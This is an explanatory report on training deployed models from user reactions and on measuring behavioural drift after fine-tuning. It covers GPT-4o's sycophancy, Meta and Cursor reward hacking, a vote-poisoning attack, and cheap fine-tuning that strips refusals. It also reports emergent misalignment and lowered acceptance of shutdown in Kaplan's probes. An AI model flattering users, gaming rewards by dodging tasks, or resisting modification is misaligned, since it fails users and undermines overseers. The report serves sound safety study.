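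RL-MIA succeeded for 57.9% of people and BREP-MI for 52.1%. An attack counted as successful only if both the recogniser and a separate evaluator identified the right person. Withholding the scores lowered the success rate by only about six percentage points on faces, but the drop was larger for palm prints (from 54.0% to 20.0%) and irises (from 90.7% to 66.0%). These figures aren't comparable with the white-box results, because the images were much smaller and the face recogniser was only 79.0% accurate. Torp and colleagues expect white-box attacks to do better on larger images, since researchers have mostly tested black-box and label-only attacks at low resolution.

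Liu and Zhu studied quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In their tests, a white-box attack could get no usable gradient from an 8-bit model. But that protects the faces only from attacks that need the gradient. RL-MIA doesn't need it, and still succeeded for 53.6% of people when the face recogniser was reduced to 4 bits, which also lowered the model's accuracy to 74.4%. An attacker who has the weights could also try calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, which is how researchers broke similar defences against adversarial examples.

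Liu and Zhu's method, which chooses each layer's precision with privacy in mind, worked better. On palm prints, it cut RL-MIA's success from 54% to 26%, while accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 96.6%. But they tested it mainly against existing attacks, and NegLS had also looked strong until someone changed the attack's loss and step size together.

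## ChatGPT and Cursor: models retrained on their users' reactions

When a developer trains a model on what its users do, the users can change the model. The usual warning is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users turned abusive in 2016, but it is uncertain how much Tay learned from them. It repeated sentences when users told it to, so some of its most notorious posts involved no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but did not fully explain how Tay learned, so outsiders can't separate what it learned from what users dictated.

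OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have since described how they trained models on users' reactions and what went wrong. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, and outsiders cannot check them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, ChatGPT became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

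The cause was a periodic update, not continuous learning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, about one every two months. For each update, it fine-tuned a pretrained model on examples of good responses and then used reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals, such as whether the response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

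The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented scores shows how a change in weighting can have this effect.

| Answer | Main reward | Vote reward | Total if the main reward counts for 80% | Total if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
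| Frank | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score when the main reward's weight is below 62.5%, even though the main reward alone is higher for the frank answer.

OpenAI has not published the real weights or claimed to have isolated the cause. The same update included changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used the votes in this way before. But OpenAI's first statement describes votes as a normal part of its training, so the new part may have been the separate reward rather than the use of votes.

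### Why the tests passed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability, behaviour and safety, and expert testers talked to it. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company relied on the good test results and released the new version despite the testers' vague unease. Willison considers this decision the biggest mistake.

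The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included user votes, and the update had trained the model to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down votes. A good result was evidence that the training had worked, but not that it had used the right reward.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each conversation), which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

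OpenAI then promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

Several of these rules strengthen staged release, in which a developer gives a new version to a few people first and can stop before it reaches everyone. This limits the damage only if the developer acts on what those people report. In April 2025, OpenAI received a warning during the early stages and discounted it.

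### How far a reaction reward can move a model

Meta published figures on the strength of this effect in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 70B on the "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Because users do so for only about one reply in 1,000, the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the chance of a reaction and used its prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The three versions differed only in the weight on the Love reward. They tested each one on at least a million prompts from real users.

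| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from 1,000 to about 1,280 reactions per million replies. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert judgements. According to the paper's introduction, the training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in that score.

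The extra goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. People often leave a Love reaction when they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training therefore made goodbyes more common, even though a goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on the Love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

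A Love reaction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something a developer can't measure, such as whether a reply helped. The proxy had looked excellent beforehand, because across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in real Love reactions. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to raise the score. Reinforcement learning makes every feature that raises the score more common, including features that had merely accompanied good replies. The more weight the proxy gets in training, the more the model changes in ways that raise the score without improving its replies.

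The predictor correctly forecast that Love reactions would rise, but the problem was what a Love reaction measures. Han and colleagues also found that the predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom give a refusal a Love reaction.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

A later case at OpenAI involved no user votes, but it shows how far a reward's effects can spread. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The company traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", a personality users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other replies to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but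 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The reward applied only to Nerdy, yet during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without that personality. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced it, because the model's own responses became examples for fine-tuning. The company withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and mentions of goblins rose again in its responses, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding product. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not be enough to stop a habit once the model's responses have entered its successors' training data.

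### Cursor Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX now owns (Cursor, 2026), retrains some of its models much more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. By September 2025, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions interrupt people's work, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

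Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only when p is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 instead. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

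To turn these rewards into changes in the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

∇J = average of [ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here J is the expected reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward it earned, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. In the simplified example, an acceptance raises the probability of showing that suggestion, and a rejection lowers it by a third as much. The two effects balance at the same 25% threshold, when users reject three suggestions for each one they accept, and the model never has to output an estimate of p.

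The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. After each update, the existing records describe what the previous model did, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and collect fresh reactions before it can update the model again. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

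### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is a model that carries out requests by reading files, editing code and running commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated projects, but the person giving the instructions is harder to simulate than the computer, which is fairly easy. Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says on a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital (*How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*) that a model can also sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there.

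In March 2026, Cursor described a way to train on real users instead. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company does the following:

1. Serve the current checkpoint to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Record how they respond, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Convert their responses into rewards.
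4. Adjust the model's weights.
5. Run the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
6. If the tests find no significant decline, release the checkpoint and start again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. A/B tests of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
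| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82%. Chance could easily produce such a difference with 1,000 edits in each group, but almost never with a million. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a vote, though a faulty edit can stay because nobody has noticed the fault.

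### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Like Meta's chatbot, Composer developed behaviour that raised its reward without helping anyone.

**Broken tool calls.** An agent acts by issuing tool calls, formatted commands such as a request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns nothing.

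Training can make broken calls more common without directly rewarding them. It lowers the probability of failed attempts, and because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, broken calls can become more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but this effect could produce them without any intention. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

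**Needless questions.** Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because a question contained no code to penalise. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and without a correction the rate of editing would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

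In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not attempting the work. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but its designers intended this, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. Someone who asks an agent to build a feature loses much more when it does nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, but also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when the work isn't done. They treat each hack as a bug report. Their argument is persuasive for broken tool calls, which frustrate the user at once, but less so for flattery, since the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering version. They acknowledge that their argument assumes the reward captures what users want.

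Models also find shortcuts in simulated training. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described artificial tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from the code. On one task, the model found a deleted function's definition in a leftover cache file. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring.

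The same post describes a more precise way to correct a fault such as a bad tool call. One failed call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so the model learns little about that call from the reward. Cursor instead inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce probabilities closer to those when the hint is absent.

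### Rolling back a model that changes every few hours

OpenAI recognised the problem with its GPT-4o update about two days after the rollout finished, and it knew which update to undo when it restored the earlier version. Cursor could release nine or ten checkpoints in two days, so its engineers might have to find out which one introduced a fault before they could choose an earlier one to restore.

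Small declines can also escape a test that compares each checkpoint only with the one before. If ten checkpoints in a row each lose 0.5% on some measure, every step may look like noise, but the total loss is about 5%. Catching it requires comparing checkpoints with a fixed reference under controlled conditions. The short cycle does, however, let Cursor release a correction on the same day it finds the fault.

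### Votes cast to mislead

Most users who rewarded flattery presumably voted sincerely. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an insincere user could alter a model on purpose. Their attacker can only write prompts and vote on the replies. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then votes for that answer when it appears.

The researchers simulated this on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with 2,000 training examples, 200 of them supplied by the attacker. When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an ordinary regression test would probably have missed the attack.

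The model repeated false facts less often in open-ended answers. At ordinary doses of poisoned examples, it went back to its original answer, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false claim only 16% of the time. It picked up an insecure coding habit much more easily, showing it in 60% of its open-ended solutions after 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to teach it a new fact.

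Honest votes don't necessarily outweigh a few malicious ones, though developers often assume they will. In a test with false financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. This is probably because honest votes mostly concern other subjects, so their gradients don't cancel the attacker's.

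These results show the attack is possible, but not how well it would work on a commercial product. Commercial training uses far more data and may include filters that outsiders can't inspect. The effect also depends on the training method. With a second common method, the rate for false statements about the invented animal was only about 11%, although the paper describes the effects as comparable. Nobody appears to have reported such an attack on ChatGPT or Cursor.

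Developers guard against adversarial reactions in different ways. Meta left them in the data for its Love predictor and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which is harder to fake than a vote. But an insecure line of code may stay because it works and nobody has noticed the weakness.

### The case for continual updating

Freezing a model at release would avoid these problems, but *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that it would create others, mainly data drift. Software libraries and markets change, recommendation systems alter their users' tastes, companies and regulators set new goals, and users make requests unlike anything in the training data. The paper concludes that a model should keep learning if its task is too complex to master in advance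 and it still receives a reliable reward after release.

Their strongest commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using live results to update the system that matches drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft reported millions of additional rides a year and over $30 million in extra annual revenue. Before the full release, it repeatedly switched between the old and new systems to measure the difference.

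Cursor Tab is another of their examples, but it is weaker evidence for continual learning. Its published figures compare one new model with one old one, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from continued updates and how much from a reward that discouraged bad suggestions. A developer could also have used that reward once and then frozen the model.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed model is safer because people can test it thoroughly. They argue that a model which no longer fits its surroundings is unsafe too, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback model in case the learning model performs badly. Their argument applies only where the developer can trust the reward, and finding such a reward is the main difficulty. Lyft can count completed rides, but OpenAI's plentiful user votes were a poor measure of whether ChatGPT's answers were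 good for the people who voted.

Staleness is a good reason to update a model, but not necessarily every few hours. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt, although they would prefer a system that triggers its own updates. They also note that Tab is updated so often partly because the policy gradient needs fresh data, not only because programming changes quickly. A company that retrained monthly could keep up with most new software libraries and would have weeks to test each version. It would learn more slowly from its users, but outsiders would have fewer successive versions to compare for traces of users' private work. If it also trained on fewer interactions, less of that work would end up in the weights.

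## Measuring behavioural drift after further training

Further training can change answers that have nothing to do with the new data, so a developer may not know what to test, even with weeks to do it. The update that made GPT-4o flattering passed OpenAI's tests partly because none of them covered flattery.

### Why training on one task changes others

A neural network uses the same weights for different tasks, so training on some inputs changes its answers to others, as in the hospital's readmission classifier. The training loss measures errors only on the current examples, so if the old examples are left out, the training algorithm gets no signal that the model's answers to them are getting worse.

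Researchers call a severe case of this "catastrophic forgetting". In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained one network in turn on ten Atari games that this kind of network can learn to play at human level or better. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. The network never learned to play more than one game, because the weights that mattered for one game changed to suit the next.

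### Harmless data and weaker refusals

A chatbot's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights as its other behaviour, so further training can weaken them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, then gave them 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to undo its safety training cost less than $0.20 and made it follow almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets with no harmful purpose also weakened both models' safeguards, though less.

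Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model may forget its safety training, or training on data that reward only helpfulness may upset the balance between helping and refusing.

Kaplan (2026) measured a similar effect in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions, then gave them 35 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points. The refusal rate of Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, fell by 31 points with reasoning switched off and by 9 points with it on, though the 9-point drop could be chance. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory.

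### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including the claim that AI should enslave humanity. This spread from a narrow task to general behaviour is known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and did not appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on both the flawed code and the context in which the model learned to write it.

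Misalignment after further training can be rare. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson in which nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format, so a test that uses only ordinary conversation may underestimate the problem.

Giordani argues that such training weakens a model's existing safety training more than it teaches new behaviour. Reward hacking can have similar effects. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that had learned to cheat on its rewards in coding tasks then behaved badly in six evaluations, some of them unrelated to code.

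### Changed habits and lost abilities

A lower test score doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. They asked whether each number was prime and told the models to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which looked like a serious decline in mathematical ability.

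The June version had mostly stopped writing out steps. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called 99.7% of the numbers composite (not prime). Answering this way would score about 50% on a test that is half primes, almost 100% on a test of composites alone, and almost zero on a test of primes alone.

Critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. Either one can harm a business by stopping its prompt from working. The study's figures partly support the critics. When the prompt asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the gap disappeared. The March version had done well mainly because it wrote out the steps. But the study never got the June version to write out the steps on these questions, so it doesn't show that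 the June version still had the ability.

The same test shows how a change in the order of a model's answer and reasoning can look like a gain in ability. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% in March to 76.2% in June. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct answer, which came too late to count. In June it reasoned first. For programming tasks, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the code ran exactly as the model returned it, so extra formatting around working code could also lower a score.

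### A test that measures its own noise

A language model's output is partly random, so two runs of an unchanged model will differ. Kaplan set out to measure how large a difference must be to count as drift.

He studied a model's stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, which he calls dispositions. The first set of questions, which he calls self-interest, tests whether the model would turn down extra resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. The second tests whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 probes. The third set is the 35 harmful requests. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each reply, and the aligned rate is the share of replies it classifies as acceptable.

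To create drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all while keeping the amount of training constant. He then compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

He estimated the noise by running every probe twice on every version of the model. The two samples come from the same weights, so the true difference between them is zero. On self-interest, they typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across 40 versions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance.

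Most of the noise came from the randomness of the models. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and when it reread a reply, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Asking more questions would therefore add much more precision than improving the classifier. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and the check on their accuracy was small. Kaplan labelled 20 replies, and an AI assistant labelled 60.

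The smallest drift that a test will detect 80% of the time is

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measured difference. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable difference takes four times as many questions.

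The smallest drift the test can detect also depends on how often the model gives the aligned answer at the start. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest probes, and the test could detect a drift of about 3 points. Llama's rate was about 63%, and its minimum was 8 to 11 points. The minimum was higher for Llama because a yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.05 at 95% and 0.23 at 63%. For the harmful requests, with only 35 questions, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

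### What the test found

The table shows the percentage-point change in the aligned rate on self-interest and the share of separate medical questions that the models answered with harmful advice. Kaplan did not train Llama on the two smaller mixtures.

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
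|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% | 40% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% | 53% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted further with each increase in the harmful share, although the 4.7-point change at a 25% share could be chance. The measured rates of harmful advice are probably underestimates for both models, because the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

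A small amount of reasoning was enough to keep most of the drift out of the answers. In a separate run at the 75% share, self-interest drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence, drift was about 15 points, compared with 23 without filler, but that difference is less certain.

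He offers three possible explanations. The fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may let the original safety training influence the answer. Reasoning also pushes every version's aligned rate towards 100%, which leaves less room for differences, but that can't account for a 30-point gap. Including reasoning in the fine-tuning examples would test the first explanation.

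The model did not seem to plan bad behaviour and then conceal it. At the 75% share, its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. However, the same classifier judged both the reasoning and the answers, and Kaplan had checked the classifier only on answers.

He also measured how far the models' internal values had moved in directions associated with particular traits. At the 75% share, Qwen's power-seeking reading and its self-interest score with reasoning off had both moved 71% as far as they did when all the answers were harmful. But training on correct advice had already moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then added, without making the model behave worse. So the internal reading shows that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

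An overall score would have missed the drift in a preliminary run that measured seven dimensions of behaviour with reasoning on. Qwen trained only on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), but self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. If each dimension counts equally, those two falls lower the average by about 5 points, which is within that run's margin of error. Kaplan wrote new questions on these two dimensions for the main experiments, where self-interest fell by 12 points. A smaller fall was likely because he had picked the dimensions with the largest effects.

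The findings come from two small models that the researcher changed deliberately. Two AI judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The self-interest questions that looked most like a test did not produce more or less drift than the others, but the study has no sample of real users' questions for comparison.

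### What "no change" leaves possible

Suppose a developer puts 300 fixed questions to a model before and after an update, and finds no changed answers. If the update changes a share p of all such answers, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 independent questions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p for which that chance is at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a test only rules out a rate of changed answers above 1%, a service that answers a million similar questions a day could be giving up to 10,000 changed answers. When a test finds no changed answers, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions tested, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

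Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one. If the 300 probes are 50 questions in six wordings each, and the answers to all six wordings of a question always change together, the limit rises to 5.8%. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between wordings up to tripled the variance of a comparison. He also calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. The evaluation by Betley and colleagues used eight questions.

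A finding of no change also holds only for the settings tested. At the 75% share with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the change in self-interest ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so Kaplan could rule out a drop of more than about 3 points. That limit doesn't account for differences of up to 3 points between the servers he used. With reasoning off, self-interest fell by 30 points. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so he recommends testing a model both ways.

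### Drift in the reasoning itself

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to check for bad behaviour, and further training can make that reasoning harder to follow. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model only when its final answer is correct. The wording of the reasoning can therefore change without affecting the reward. They prove that this language drift has no upper limit under such training, but does have one under ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of written examples.

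They then trained three small models with both methods on school mathematics problems, using five random starting points each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed other models parts of it without the question and had them guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate when the reasoning came from the versions trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

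Before training, Qwen's output already contained a correct answer to 61% of the problems, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover a new way to solve a task, and that Qwen mostly needed to learn to stop after answering. They tested only three models on one dataset, so other differences between the models could also explain the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama and Gemma models trained from different starting points also became worse at following each other's reasoning, so a copy trained on the same task may not interpret a model's reasoning reliably.

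Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift includes the answers, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that keeping reasoning readable limits reward. Under that definition, a model has drifted if it becomes certain of the right answer where people often get it wrong, even if every sentence it writes is clear. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that the reasoning would then no longer mean what it used to.

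### Safety classifiers built on a changing model

Some operators detect harmful text with a small classifier that reads a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. Updating the language model can change the embeddings while the classifier stays the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and then added noise to the embeddings. Before the noise was added, the classifiers ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one at least 85% of the time. With a noise level of only 0.02 to 0.03, they did so about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

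The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched only the confidence scores could easily miss the failure. Testing the classifier on labelled comments after each update would reveal the errors, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier every time.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how small a shift can do this. According to the paper, a noise level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree. But its formula for random noise applies that level separately to each of at least 896 numbers. For an embedding of length 1, this gives noise with a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which would turn the embedding by about 30 degrees. The researchers also acknowledge that a real update may shift embeddings differently from artificial noise.

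### Replaying old data

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data, so that the loss covers both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that forgetting does not occur when a network trains on all its tasks together, but the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks. Training on the old examples again also weakens any privacy guarantee they had.

Replaying old examples during further training protects only the behaviour those examples cover. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model further safety training on chat prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. They used new safety training rather than replay, but replaying only chats would also leave the model's behaviour on agentic tasks unprotected.

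### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, doesn't need the old data during later training. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value after the old training, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold each weight near its old value. F_i is the stiffness of the spring. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines it as the average, over the old data, of the squared gradient of the log probability:

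F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

Suppose the hospital has four old patients, each with one admission and two conditions, and three of them returned. The classifier gave each a 75% chance of returning. The gradients for the admissions and conditions weights are 0.25 and 0.50 for a patient who returned, and −0.75 and −1.50 for one who didn't. Averaging the squares gives F = 0.19 for the admissions weight and 0.75 for the conditions weight. The hospital then adds a third input, visits to its new follow-up clinic. This input was zero for every old patient, so its weight has F = 0. With λ = 1, moving each weight by 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.004 for admissions, 0.015 for conditions and 0 for clinic visits. Training can therefore adjust the clinic weight freely and leave the old predictions almost unchanged.

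The penalty treats each weight separately, which is an approximation. Raising the admissions weight by 0.2 and lowering the conditions weight by 0.1 would leave all four old scores the same but still add a penalty of 0.0075.

With this method, the Atari network learned to play several games instead of one. In a test on handwritten digits, a penalty that constrained every weight equally protected the old task but kept the network from learning the new one properly, while elastic weight consolidation allowed both. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples were enough to estimate F for its image classifiers, so the calculation can take little compute. However, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original paper derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that Huszár questioned in 2018 whether it suits longer sequences,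 which monthly retraining would create.

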